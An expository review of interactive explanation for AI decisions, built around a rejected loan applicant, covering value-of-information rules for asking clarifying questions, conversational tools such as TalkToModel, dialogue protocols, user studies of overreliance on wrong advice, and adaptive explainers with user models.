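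The example depends on Bob making mistakes. The paper usually assumes that people choose perfectly, but with these pay-offs a perfect chooser would replace the roof whatever Alice said, so her answer would be worth nothing. The example also works for a perfect chooser if keeping the roof is worth 4 instead of 1 when only drought causes fires. A perfect chooser then keeps the roof unless Alice mentions the thatch, so citing the thatch has a goodness of 1 and citing the drought has a goodness of 0.

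In an example from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and finds Charlie cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason and wonders whether the birthday is another. If he asks Alice why Charlie is cross and she says "because you were late", he can infer that the birthday did not matter, since she would have mentioned it. This is the best answer, but Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation excludes it because it cites something Bob already knew.

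The loan applicant may reason the same way. If the bank mentions only her savings, she may conclude that nothing else she cares about counted against her. That conclusion is safe only if the bank knows what caused the decision and wants to help her, as the model assumes speakers do.

### A default for listeners with unknown aims

Alice could tailor her answer because she knew what Bob had to decide. For cases where the speaker has no idea why someone is asking, Harding and colleagues propose a stand-in called the manipulation game. They imagine that the listener has to pick one variable to change, in the hope of changing the outcome, without knowing which circumstances he will face. His score for picking variable *X* is

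*R*(*X*) = Σ<sub>*u*′</sub> *P*(*u*′) × Manipulates(*X*, *u*′)

The sum covers all possible values *u*′ of the outside factors, each weighted by its probability. Manipulates(*X*, *u*′) is 1 if some change to *X* would change the outcome in those circumstances, and 0 otherwise. A good explanation leads the listener to pick a variable with a high score.

Suppose that 20 per cent of houses are thatched and that there is a drought 70 per cent of the time. The score is then the share of cases in which changing the variable makes a difference:

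| Variable Bob changes | A fire takes both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | 70% | 30% |
| Drought | 20% | 80% |

If a fire requires both drought and thatch, changing the roof matters only when there is a drought, which is 70 per cent of the time. If either is enough, changing the roof matters only when there is no drought. Alice should therefore cite the thatch, the rarer factor, when a fire requires both, and the drought when either is enough. In experiments, people also tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome requires several causes together, and the usual one when any of them would be enough.

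Using this score is a sensible default for answering a stranger who is merely curious. It suits a rejected applicant less well, because the score averages over possible circumstances and ignores her actual ones. She wants to change the decision made about her, and the variable that would change it in most circumstances may be one she cannot change.

### What a question is worth

An explainer can also find out what the listener needs by asking. Suppose 60 per cent of a bank's rejected applicants could raise only their income, and 40 per cent could raise only their savings. The bank knows these figures but not which group each applicant is in. A letter that names one change helps at most 60 per cent of the rejected applicants. If the bank first asks each applicant which change she could make, it can help everyone.

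Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general formula for this gain, which they use to decide when an AI assistant should ask its user a question. Let θ be what the user needs, *b*(θ) the probability the assistant gives to each possible need, and *U*(θ, *a*) the value of response *a* to someone with that need. Without asking, the best the assistant can expect is

*V*(*b*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> *b*(θ) × *U*(θ, *a*)

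The value of a question *q* is the improvement it brings on average:

VoI(*q*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y* | *q*, *b*) × *V*(*b*<sub>*y*</sub>) − *V*(*b*)

where *y* is a possible answer, *p*(*y* | *q*, *b*) is its probability, and *b*<sub>*y*</sub> is what the assistant would believe after hearing it. The assistant asks if this value exceeds the cost of the question to the user.

If a useful letter is worth 1 and a useless one is worth 0, a letter sent without asking has an expected value of 0.6. After either answer the bank knows what to write, so the expected value rises to 1. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the burden it creates is less than 0.4 of the value of a useful letter. If 95 per cent of rejected applicants could raise only their income, that limit would fall to 0.05. A useful letter is worth more when the stakes are higher, so a question that would be a nuisance after a refused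 phone contract may well be worth asking after a refused mortgage.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, it scored 5.01 when the penalty for each question was 0.05, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. But when the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, which was worse than the 0 scored by an assistant that asked nothing. The rule depends on a language model's estimates of what the user wants, and it can still lead an assistant to ask too many questions.

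Instead of asking first, the bank could send everyone the letter about income and let those it does not help write back. If writing back takes as much effort as answering a question, this takes less effort overall, because only 40 per cent of applicants have to do it. Asking first is then better only if getting the wrong letter, apart from the effort of writing back, is more than one and a half times as bad for an applicant as having to answer the question. That could easily happen if an applicant changes jobs because of the letter, or gives up without replying.

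In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that chooses whether to answer an ambiguous question or ask for clarification first. When users could correct its answers, it asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods tested needed more. In a simulated kitchen, it satisfied about half of the users' preferences, about as many as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. Ordinary reasoning models sought very little clarification when given more effort to think, and seemed to use that effort to polish their answers. These assistants carried out requests and did not explain decisions, but an explainer faces the same choice between asking and answering.

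### Strevens's objection

All this assumes that what counts as a good explanation depends partly on the listener, which many philosophers deny. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens analyses explanation as "something out in the world, a set of facts to be discovered" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book). He compares studying how people communicate explanations to an astronomer studying the atmosphere. Doing so helps us see the stars clearly, but the stars are the same for every observer.

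Potochnik (2016), in *Scientific Explanation*, replies that the audience's interests help settle which facts explain. Vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for companions that have not. Some biologists who ask why the bats share food rather than keep it may want to know what advantage sharing brings. The answer is that other bats feed the sharer in return on nights when it would otherwise risk starving. Others may want to know how the habit spreads, perhaps through genes or through learning. Both groups are asking about the same event and the same contrast case, but the answer that satisfies one does not satisfy the other. Potochnik adds that combining the two answers would make a worse explanation for both groups, because readers would wrongly assume the extra facts bear on their question.

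Her example shows that an explainer who knows the event and the contrast case may still not know what to say. The example may not refute Strevens, who could say that both answers describe parts of one larger set of facts. But the argument for interaction does not depend on refuting him. As Potochnik quotes him, Strevens describes the explanations people give as attempts to convey "some part" of the causal facts, and somebody has to choose the part. Lewis accepts that there is a complete explanation that does not depend on any audience, but thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey it.

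Strevens is right that the applicant's interests cannot make something a cause of the bank's refusal if it played no role in the decision, though they can make her savings more worth mentioning than her income.

### Could a fixed text do the same job?

A bank does not have to choose between causes if it can list them all. In the example with two groups of applicants, a letter that gave both an income and a savings figure would help everyone, and the bank would not need to ask them a question. Reading one more sentence probably takes less effort than answering a question, so the longer letter is better here.

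The longer the list of possible changes, the more effort it saves to ask the applicant questions instead. Suppose there are 20 possible changes and each applicant can make only one of them. With a full list, she has to read 20 items. With five well-chosen yes-or-no questions, the right change can be found and she has to read only that one. Asking takes less effort overall as long as answering a question takes less than about 3.8 times as much effort as reading an item. Clear headings would narrow the difference, since she could skip most of the list. But no list can cover every mix of higher income and higher savings that would bring her total to 225,000.

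The communication model can also favour longer answers. In another of its examples, two housemates have both drunk Bob's milk, and he wants to confront whoever did it. In the paper, naming both has a pay-off of 1 and naming only one has a pay-off of 0.5. Alice should therefore name both unless the penalty for the longer answer exceeds the penalty for the shorter one by more than 0.5.

In the loan example, finding out beforehand what applicants typically need would not help the bank further. It already knows this, which is why it can help 60 per cent of them without asking. To help more of them without asking, it has to predict what each applicant needs. If it could predict from an applicant's file which change she could make, and was right nine times out of ten, a question would be worth only 0.1. Systems that keep a user model, an estimate of what a particular user knows and wants, try to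 make such predictions.

*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports that methods for recommending recourse generally assume that the cost of each action to the person is already known. According to De Toni and Viappiani's *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), most methods also assume that an action costs everyone the same, and so may recommend plans that are unfairly costly for some people. Barocas and his co-authors warn that collecting more data about applicants' lives would intrude on their privacy. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that questions can be intrusive too, but an applicant can see what the bank is asking and decline to answer. Dong and colleagues say that users should always have that option.

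### When people cannot say what they need

A question is useful only if the answers are reliable enough. Suppose the same share of applicants in each group names the wrong change. If that share is 10 per cent, the value of the bank's question falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If it is 40 per cent, the value falls to zero, because the bank would do just as well by sending everyone the letter about income.

Such mistakes are likely if the bank asks an open question such as "What would you like to know?" An applicant who has never seen the lending rule would struggle to say whether she needs to hear about income or savings. Choosing between concrete options, such as earning 10,000 more and saving 5,000 more, is easier. De Toni and Viappiani's method shows people small sets of options and, after each choice, updates its estimate of how hard different changes are for them. In tests on real-world datasets,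 it found good personal plans within a few rounds. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) presents an interface based on a similar method, in which users express preferences only about features that the algorithm has selected. Users don't have to describe their needs, but they also can't raise anything the designers left out.

Offering options does not help someone who does not know that a cause exists. If the bank's software marked the applicant down because of where she lives, she might never think to ask about it, and a menu of incomes and savings would not prompt her to. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* describes a related gap in its own model, which assumes that the listener already knows all the variables. Explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener did not know about. An interactive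 explainer should therefore volunteer some facts, such as the use of an input that the applicant may have grounds to challenge.

How much a question burdens someone also depends on when it comes and what else they have to do. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research in which people's performance at a task depended on when someone interrupted them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one human helper, so that a question about one task uses up attention the helper may need for the others. A loan officer with 50 open files has to divide their attention in this way, but an applicant with a single refusal does not.

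Only experiments can therefore show whether an exchange reveals what people need without demanding too much effort from them. Dong and colleagues chose the effort value for each question themselves, and they describe measuring people's mental effort as a major open challenge. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models to play the users, and they call tests with real people an important next step. To find out whether applicants gain more from a dialogue than from a well-designed letter, researchers have to give some people the dialogue and others the letter, then measure what each group understands and does.

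## Letting the user choose the questions

The simplest kind of interactive explanation leaves the choice of question to the user. The explainer keeps no model of the user and gives the same answer to everyone who asks the same question about the same case. An applicant who can increase only her savings can ask about savings, so the bank doesn't have to find out what she needs. But she has to know what to ask, and some tools help her with this more than others.

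### Four ways to ask

A what-if tool lets the user change the data and see what the software would then decide. The loan applicant could enter savings of 30,000 and see an approval. Like the bank employee's test with an income of 90,000, the tool leaves her other data unchanged, so it can't show her how a better-paid job would affect the decision.

A dashboard offers several explanation methods, usually under separate tabs, such as one for feature attributions and another for the nearest counterfactual. The user doesn't have to think of changes to try, but she does have to know which tab answers her question and how to read the result. A menu lists questions in everyday language, such as "What is the smallest change that would have got me the loan?", and runs a suitable method for the one she picks. She doesn't need to know the methods, but she can ask only the listed questions. In a free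 conversation, she types questions in her own words, and a program has to work out what she means.

These tools don't change the software they explain, but some other interactive systems do. In the "explanatory debugging" that Kulesza and colleagues described in 2015, for example, users correct a model after seeing its explanations. A loan officer who noticed that the bank's software relied on postcodes could tell it to stop, which would change its later decisions. Such feedback can repair a fault that a what-if tool only reveals. However, an explanation can stop being true when the software changes, which makes it harder to test what users have learned. In the experiments below, the software stayed the same.

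Many professionals want to ask follow-up questions about explanations. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who used explanation methods in their work. Twenty-four of the 26 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 25 said that conversations with a model would be an important improvement. They all used methods such as LIME, but only 11 understood LIME in detail, and none understood any other method in detail. A conversation would save them from choosing and running the methods, but they could still misread the results. Perhaps for this reason, 24 also wanted to be told how accurate each explanation was.

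### How TalkToModel answers a question

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that holds such conversations about any classifier that works on tables of data. It answers a question in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a command. For example, a user might ask what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index were 10 points higher. The command selects these patients, adds 10 to their body mass index and requests the predictions.
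2. The program runs the command. In this example, the model predicts diabetes for 53.2 per cent of the patients before the change and 69.9 per cent after it.
3. The program inserts the results into a ready-made sentence, which also repeats the conditions, such as "age greater than 30".

If the user then asks which features matter most "for these people", another command retrieves the earlier selection. The system has about two dozen operations, which can be combined. Some of them would answer the loan applicant's questions:

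| Question | Operation | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| What if I had saved 5,000 more? | change, then predict | Alters her data and reruns the software |
| What would have got me the loan? | cfe | Searches for counterfactual explanations |
| Which of my details mattered most? | topk | Ranks the inputs by feature attribution |
| When does the software make mistakes? | mistakes | Looks for patterns in the cases it got wrong |
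| What do you mean by "savings"? | define | Looks up a stored definition |

The "change" operation, like a what-if tool, alters only the features the user names, so the figure of 69.9 per cent leaves out the effect of any rise in blood glucose that might come with weight gain.

For questions about feature importance, the program computes several feature attributions. It slightly alters the features that each attribution ranks highest and keeps the attribution for which this changes the prediction most.

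The first step is the most likely to go wrong. Slack and colleagues trained the translating model on 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands for each dataset, generated from templates. While the model writes a command, the program blocks anything that would make it invalid. This guarantees that the command will run, but not that it is the one the user meant. On reworded test questions, the best model produced exactly the right command 64 per cent of the time for credit data, 66 per cent for data on reoffending and 77 per cent for diabetes data. When the question needed a combination of operations not in the training data, the figures were 24 to 51 per cent. A user may therefore get a true answer to a question she did not ask, although she can catch some of these errors by reading the conditions in the reply.

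Newer systems leave the translation to a general-purpose language model. The one in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses such a model to interpret the question and pick from a fixed set of explanation operations. The explanation methods still supply the values in the answer, which reduces the risk that the language model will invent them. (The full system also corrects users' misreadings.)

### Rules for the conversation

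A person who gets an explanation may want to dispute it or ask for a different one. A dialogue protocol sets out which moves each side can make at each point.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, based theirs on 398 real explanation dialogues, taken from sources such as journalists' interviews, chatbot logs and court transcripts. In their protocol:

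- Either side can begin, the questioner with a question or the explainer with an unrequested explanation.
- After a question, the explainer can explain or ask for clarification.
- After an explanation, the questioner can accept it, ask a follow-up question or start an argument.
- In an argument, the other side can concede, reply with a counter-argument or explain further. The conversation then returns to the explanation or ends.

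They tested the protocol with 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes. A program tracked the opponent's eye movements to predict which routes the opponent would build, and a hidden human operator put its predictions and reasons into words. In one dialogue, the operator explained that the opponent kept looking at a path from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player replied that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the operator conceded.

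Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. The set-up partly explains this figure, because the operator kept to the protocol and ended any dialogue in which the player broke it. The other five included out-of-turn moves, such as starting an argument before getting an answer. Madumal and colleagues did not test whether players understood the predictions better.

The right to argue would matter to a loan applicant whose file contains a mistake. If the bank's explainer tells her that her savings were 25,000 and she objects that they were 30,000, the protocol allows the explainer to concede. But conceding would not change the decision unless the bank had connected the conversation to a procedure for correcting files.

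In *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2024) designed a dialogue game around counterfactual explanations. The user can ask why the system gave its answer, why it did not give some other answer, what range of numbers a word such as "high" covers, what a term means, and whether there is another explanation. In their example, the system classifies a beer as a Blanche because it is pale and has low bitterness. The user asks why it isn't a porter and learns that it would be one if it were brown. She asks for an alternative, and the system adds that a brown beer of low strength would also be a porter. At the end she accepts or rejects the classification.

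A loan applicant who can't save more could use this move to hear about income instead, so she would no longer be limited to the one answer that the bank's distance measure selects. The measure would still determine the order of the answers, which matters if people stop asking early.

Stepin and colleagues collected 60 dialogues about beers, basketball players and thyroid patients. Participants asked for an alternative to nearly half of the 76 counterfactuals they received, but rarely went past the second one. Almost all of them accepted the system's classification in the end. The system had classified all three test cases correctly, so the study cannot show whether the explanations helped people judge the answer or merely persuaded them to agree. One participant commented that "the system had the numbers, so I believed it from start to finish". Another said that the dialogue "did not teach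 me about how these predictions are actually computed".

The basketball classifier was right only 54 per cent of the time, but the game has no move for asking about accuracy. One participant in the beer version suggested adding one.

### Finding answers and learning how a system behaves

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant answered five questions about a diabetes model with one tool and five similar questions with the other.

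The healthcare workers answered 86 per cent of the questions with TalkToModel and got 92 per cent of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 75 per cent and got 66 per cent of those right. This means they correctly answered about 79 per cent of all the questions with TalkToModel and 49 per cent with the dashboard. The trained participants got every question they answered with TalkToModel right, but only 62.5 per cent of those they answered with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

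The difference is large, but the questions mostly tested whether people could find information. For one question, participants had to say whether glucose was more important than age for a particular patient's prediction. They could get the answer by typing the question into TalkToModel, but with the dashboard they had to find the right tab, select the patient and rank the features. Two questions of this type accounted for almost half the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard. Someone who can look up such facts quickly may still not be able to predict the model's output for the next patient.

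Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of prediction in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*. Participants first guessed whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They then studied a model's predictions for similar people, with explanations. Finally, they saw the original cases again and had to say what the model would predict, without help. During the study phase, one group picked questions from a menu, and the other read a report with all the same answers in the same order.

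The two groups started out about equal, but the menu group did significantly better in the final test (p = 0.004). Its members did not rate their own understanding any higher. Both groups had access to the same information, so the benefit must have come from how they received it. Mindlin and colleagues suggest that people think harder when they have to choose a question.

The participants who improved most tended to ask first which features mattered most and then what would happen if a single feature changed. Yet both the most and the least improved participants rated these single-feature questions least useful. The comparison covers only 15 people in each group, and those who asked more questions may have improved because they were more motivated.

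The exclusions may also have affected the main result. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded people who failed attention checks, finished too quickly, or justified a final answer by citing "work-life balance", a random feature that the explanations always ranked last. This last rule removed people who had not taken in the explanations. If one format produced more such people than the other, removing them could have changed the comparison.

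In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied free conversation about fixed explanations. Their 60 participants, from fields such as business, psychology and biology, saw images that three classifiers had labelled identically. For each classifier, an explanation method had marked the areas that most influenced its label. Participants used these explanations to judge which classifier would be most accurate on new images, both before and after one of three activities. A third talked to EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers had trained for these conversations; a third talked to LLaVA-1.5, the general model EMCEE was based on; and a third reread the explanations for 15 minutes.

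Averaged over four explanation methods, accuracy rose from 46 to 67 per cent with EMCEE, from 46 to 54 per cent with LLaVA-1.5 and from 45 to 47 per cent with rereading. Only five people tried each combination of activity and method, so the results for individual methods are rough. Unlike the menu in the previous experiment, the chatbots gave readers information they did not already have, so the improvement may come from the extra information rather than from being able to ask for it.

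The participants' 358 questions suggest that a short menu would have left out much of what they wanted to ask. About a quarter concerned basics such as "What is a deep learning model?", nearly half concerned the explanation on the screen, and the rest went beyond that explanation, for example by asking what would happen if part of the animal were hidden. Three annotators checked a sample of the chatbots' answers and judged 80 to 87 per cent of EMCEE's to be factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70 to 77 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's.

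People who talked to EMCEE also came to trust the explanations more. The researchers had picked images for which the better classifiers' explanations looked more sensible, so more trust was appropriate. The experiment did not test how that trust would affect people when an explanation accompanied a wrong answer.

### Loan decisions with wrong advice

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) did include wrong advice. They asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts about each, such as income and credit history. Participants first decided alone. They then saw an AI system's recommendation, which was right 70 per cent of the time, and could change their decision.

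One group saw only the recommendation. The other four could also explore it through the same five explanation methods, including feature attribution, a nearest counterfactual and a what-if tool, and had to view at least two explanations for each applicant. The dashboard group had a tab for each method. The menu group chose questions in a chat window. A third group used a steered version of the menu, in which the chat directed them to the three facts they had given as reasons for their first decision. The last group typed their own questions to a GPT-4-based agent, which chose a method and described the result in its own words.

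He and colleagues used two measures of whether people relied on the advice at the right times. The first is how often participants switched to it when they were initially wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often they kept their own judgement when they were initially right and the advice was wrong. A low value on the second measure means overreliance.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu | Steered menu | Language-model agent |
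|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Share of decisions correct | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Share of decisions that matched the advice | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Rightly switched to the advice | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Rightly kept own judgement | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with explanations followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, so their losses on some applicants largely cancelled their gains on others. Every group did worse than the 70 per cent accuracy they would have achieved by always following the advice. The bottom row should most worry a bank that employs loan officers to catch its software's mistakes, because people with the agent who had been right at first nearly always changed their answer to match wrong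 advice.

All four groups with explanations did significantly worse on this measure than the group without them. Choosing questions in a chat window did no clear additional harm, since the menu group's 0.23 was not significantly different from the dashboard group's 0.29. The agent group, which could converse freely, did significantly worse than the dashboard group. But each person received wrong advice on only three of the ten applicants, so individual scores are very coarse. He and colleagues also added the agent after registering their plan for the study, so they present that comparison as exploratory.

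People rated their own understanding about equally highly with the dashboard and both versions of the menu, and He and colleagues write that they found no support for their hypothesis about understanding. On one of three trust scales, all three of these groups scored higher than people who saw only the advice, but neither menu group scored significantly higher than the dashboard group. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the conversational interface can produce better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

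The agent's users did significantly worse on the objective measure of understanding than all the other groups with explanations. This measure compares the three facts participants called most important to their own decisions with a feature-attribution ranking of what mattered to the system. A participant who knew exactly how the system worked, but thought it gave too much weight to income, would score badly. The result shows that the agent's users had reasons less like the system's, even though they agreed with its advice as often as any other group. They may also have understood the system less well, but this measure can't establish that.

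### An illusion of understanding, or persuasion

He and colleagues think the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands how something works. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes classic research by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people felt they knew how things like zips and bicycles worked but lost that confidence when asked for a detailed explanation. It also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

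In the loan experiment, people who reported more understanding and trust also relied more on wrong advice. An illusion of understanding would produce this pattern, but so would persuasion. A loan officer might judge an applicant's file more harshly after reading a fluent account of its weaknesses, even if she doesn't understand how the software works and doesn't believe she does. He et al. call the interfaces "persuasive technology", but their experiment did not separate the two effects. The trust ratings do not favour the illusion either. The agent's users gave up correct judgements most often, but reported slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations (the difference in trust was not significant). Tiredness could also have played a part, as the agent's users spent an average of 62 minutes on the task.

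A further experiment could test whether the overreliance comes from an illusion of understanding or from persuasion. Before the final decision, researchers could ask some of the agent's users to explain how the software weighs an applicant's data, or to predict its decision on a new applicant. If an illusion is the cause, people who struggle with this should rate their own understanding lower and resist wrong advice more often. If persuasion is the cause, they may discover how little they know about the software and still find the case against the applicant convincing. Another group could talk to an agent that argues for each recommendation but reveals nothing about how the software works. If this group gave up correct judgements just as often, an illusion of understanding would not be needed to explain the result.

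The earlier experiments show that the illusion does not always appear. Mindlin and colleagues found the reverse, with the menu improving people's predictions but not how well they thought they understood.

### Results from 2026

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested whether conversation helps people work with a faulty model. They trained a model of hourly bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants saw charts of how each feature affected the predictions. Some could also question a language-model assistant, while the others had a page of questions and answers based on what people had asked in a trial run. After 16 practice cases with feedback, everyone made predictions without either kind of help.

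| | Assistant | Written questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Regions of large error identified | 34% | 31% |
| Average error of own predictions, in rentals | 101 | 98 |

None of the differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this, but with about 20 people per group, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Participants also made little use of either kind of help. The researchers call the results preliminary and plan a full study that includes a group with no assistance.

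Both groups predicted rentals better than the model, which had an average error of 121, but in the loan experiment every group did worse than the AI system. One possible reason for the difference is that Kruschel and colleagues warned participants about the model's errors and showed them the correct answers during practice. But participants may also have relied on common sense about cycling, and the study had no comparison group without the warning and feedback.

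*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study whose result differs from that of the loan experiment. People relied on a language model's wrong answers no more with explanations than without them. They could also look at evidence, and often used it to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. A loan officer could do the same by checking an explanation against an applicant's payslips and bank statements. These documents would reveal a wrong savings figure, but not whether the software gives savings too much weight.

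## Explainers that adapt to the user

An explainer that adapts to its user offers a stronger form of interaction than menus and what-if tools, which don't adapt. It keeps a user model, an estimate of what the user knows, misunderstands and wants, and changes its explanations accordingly. Suppose the loan applicant asks what the bank means by "threshold". An explainer with a user model would define the word, infer that she probably doesn't know how the scoring works, and explain the next point more simply. Without a user model, it would define the word and continue as before.

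Some systems adapt their explanations to broad types of user. *ProfileXAI* (2025) adjusts detail and style for three profiles: machine-learning experts, domain experts and non-technical users. Such profiles can't capture what an individual user has misunderstood, such as a chart that a loan officer has just misread. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) argued that an ideal explainer should model the user's background over many interactions. Many tutoring programs already did this by keeping explicit records of what each student knew and got wrong.

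### Constructing an explanation together

Rohlfing and colleagues argued in 2021 that explainer and listener construct an explanation together, which they call co-construction. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) describe the two activities this involves in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*. *Monitoring* means checking what the listener understands during the conversation, for example by asking about what she has just heard. *Scaffolding* means adjusting the help to what she understands and concentrating on what she is able to grasp.

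Rohlfing and colleagues think the explainer and the listener work out what the listener needs to know as they talk, whereas designers commonly assume that the gap in her knowledge is fixed and the explainer only has to find it. The loan applicant might begin by asking why the bank refused her, learn that it counts savings five times as heavily as income, and then ask whether she should stop paying off her car early, which she could not have asked at the start. The value-of-information formula discussed earlier leaves this out because it treats the user's need as something that already exists and can be revealed by a well-chosen question.

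*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) applies the idea to machine learning. In its prototype, a language model uses records of how a system produced its results.

### A user model that changes after every turn

Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025), in *SNAPE-PM*, built an explainer whose user model is open to inspection. It teaches the board game Quarto, in which each player chooses the piece that the opponent must place next. For every fact about the game, the program estimates how well the user understands it. It also rates the user as low, medium or high on four features:

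| Feature | Evidence | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Positive reactions | Whether to compare Quarto with other games |
| Cognitive load (how much of her working memory the task takes up) | Typing speed and deletions, compared with her own average | How much to say at once |
| Attentiveness | How often she reacts at all | How likely a point is to get through |
| Cooperativeness | Typed questions and comments | How to interpret silence |

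After each statement, the user can click a smiley, type something or do nothing. The program then updates its estimates by Bayes' rule. For expertise *E* at turn *t*, this means

*P*(*E*<sub>*t*</sub> | all reactions so far) ∝ *P*(latest reaction | *E*<sub>*t*</sub>) × *P*(*E*<sub>*t*</sub> | earlier reactions)

Suppose the program considers low, medium and high expertise equally likely, and expects users at those levels to react positively to 20, 40 and 60 per cent of statements. If the user clicks the approving smiley, the three probabilities become 17, 33 and 50 per cent. If she doesn't, they become 44, 33 and 22 per cent, so silence also counts as evidence. A positive reaction also raises the program's estimate of how well she understands the latest fact, and a negative one lowers it.

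The new estimates determine the next move. The program can introduce a fact with a plain statement or by comparison with a game such as chess. It predicts how well the user will understand the fact in each case:

plain statement: ½ × (1 + 0.5 × *E* / *c*)

comparison: ½ × (1 + *E*² / *c*)

Here *E* is the expected expertise, between 0 and 1, and *c* is the complexity of the fact, from 1 to 3. For a simple fact and a user with an expertise of 0.4, the plain statement scores 0.60 and the comparison 0.58. At an expertise of 0.8, the plain statement scores 0.70 and the comparison 0.82. The comparison scores higher when expertise is above 0.5, whatever the complexity. Cognitive load limits how much the program says at once. At a load of 0.6, it can present either two simple, connected facts or one harder fact. If the user doesn't seem to have understood, it can repeat the point, add detail, give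 an example or draw a comparison.

Robrecht and colleagues tested the program on five simulated users, with 140 conversations each. A knowledgeable user who frequently reacted needed 135 turns on average, while one who reacted as frequently but struggled to understand needed 482. The program mostly introduced new facts to the first user and mostly went back over old ones with the second. The fifth user changed behaviour every 30 turns. The program's estimate of her expertise fell quickly when she stopped understanding but kept reacting, and recovered very slowly when she began to understand again but rarely reacted.

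The simulated users reacted at random with fixed probabilities and never learned. The test therefore shows that the explainer treats different users differently, but not that its choices help anyone understand the game. The formulas express the designers' assumptions about learning, and only tests with people can show whether these are right. Slow recovery could also be a serious problem in practice, where users may give little feedback. Robrecht and colleagues report that people speaking to one another made substantive comments after up to 60 per cent of utterances, but people using a related program did so after 10 per cent at most.

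### Telling a language model to monitor and scaffold

A language model can keep an implicit user model, because everything the user has said stays in the conversation. Fichtel and colleagues tested whether instructions are enough to make a language model use this information well. Their 277 participants spent up to 15 minutes learning about Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. For one group, the researchers instructed the model only to act as an explainer. For the other, they also defined monitoring and scaffolding and instructed the model to apply both.

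| | Plain instructions | Monitoring and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Rating of how co-constructive the model was (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Questions about the topic answered correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Questions about applying the knowledge answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but those in the last two are not. With the longer instructions, the model asked more checking questions and the participants contributed more, but they learned no more on average. More people in this group did very well on the topic questions, and more did badly. Fichtel and colleagues see this as a sign that the method helps some people, but it may also have held others back.

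The researchers think the weakness is in scaffolding. They compared the model's explanations before and after a participant signalled confusion, which happened in 14 conversations. The explanations became about 15 per cent simpler for sleep and black holes but 38 per cent more complex for Quarto, with wide variation. Participants who explained things themselves tended to score higher, which fits earlier research on learning, though people who understand a topic also find it easier to explain. A newer model might adapt more reliably.

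### Correcting what people read into an explanation

Explaining an AI system adds a difficulty not found with ordinary subjects such as Quarto and the sleep cycle, because people can misread the explanation itself. *Explanation Navigator* reports interviews with nine people without training in machine learning about explanations of a credit decision. Seven of them assumed that the inputs in a nearest counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most. The loan applicant would make this mistake if she heard "You would have got the loan if your savings had been 30,000" and concluded that savings were the main reason for her refusal. The causal Shapley values calculated earlier attribute nearly all of her shortfall to income.

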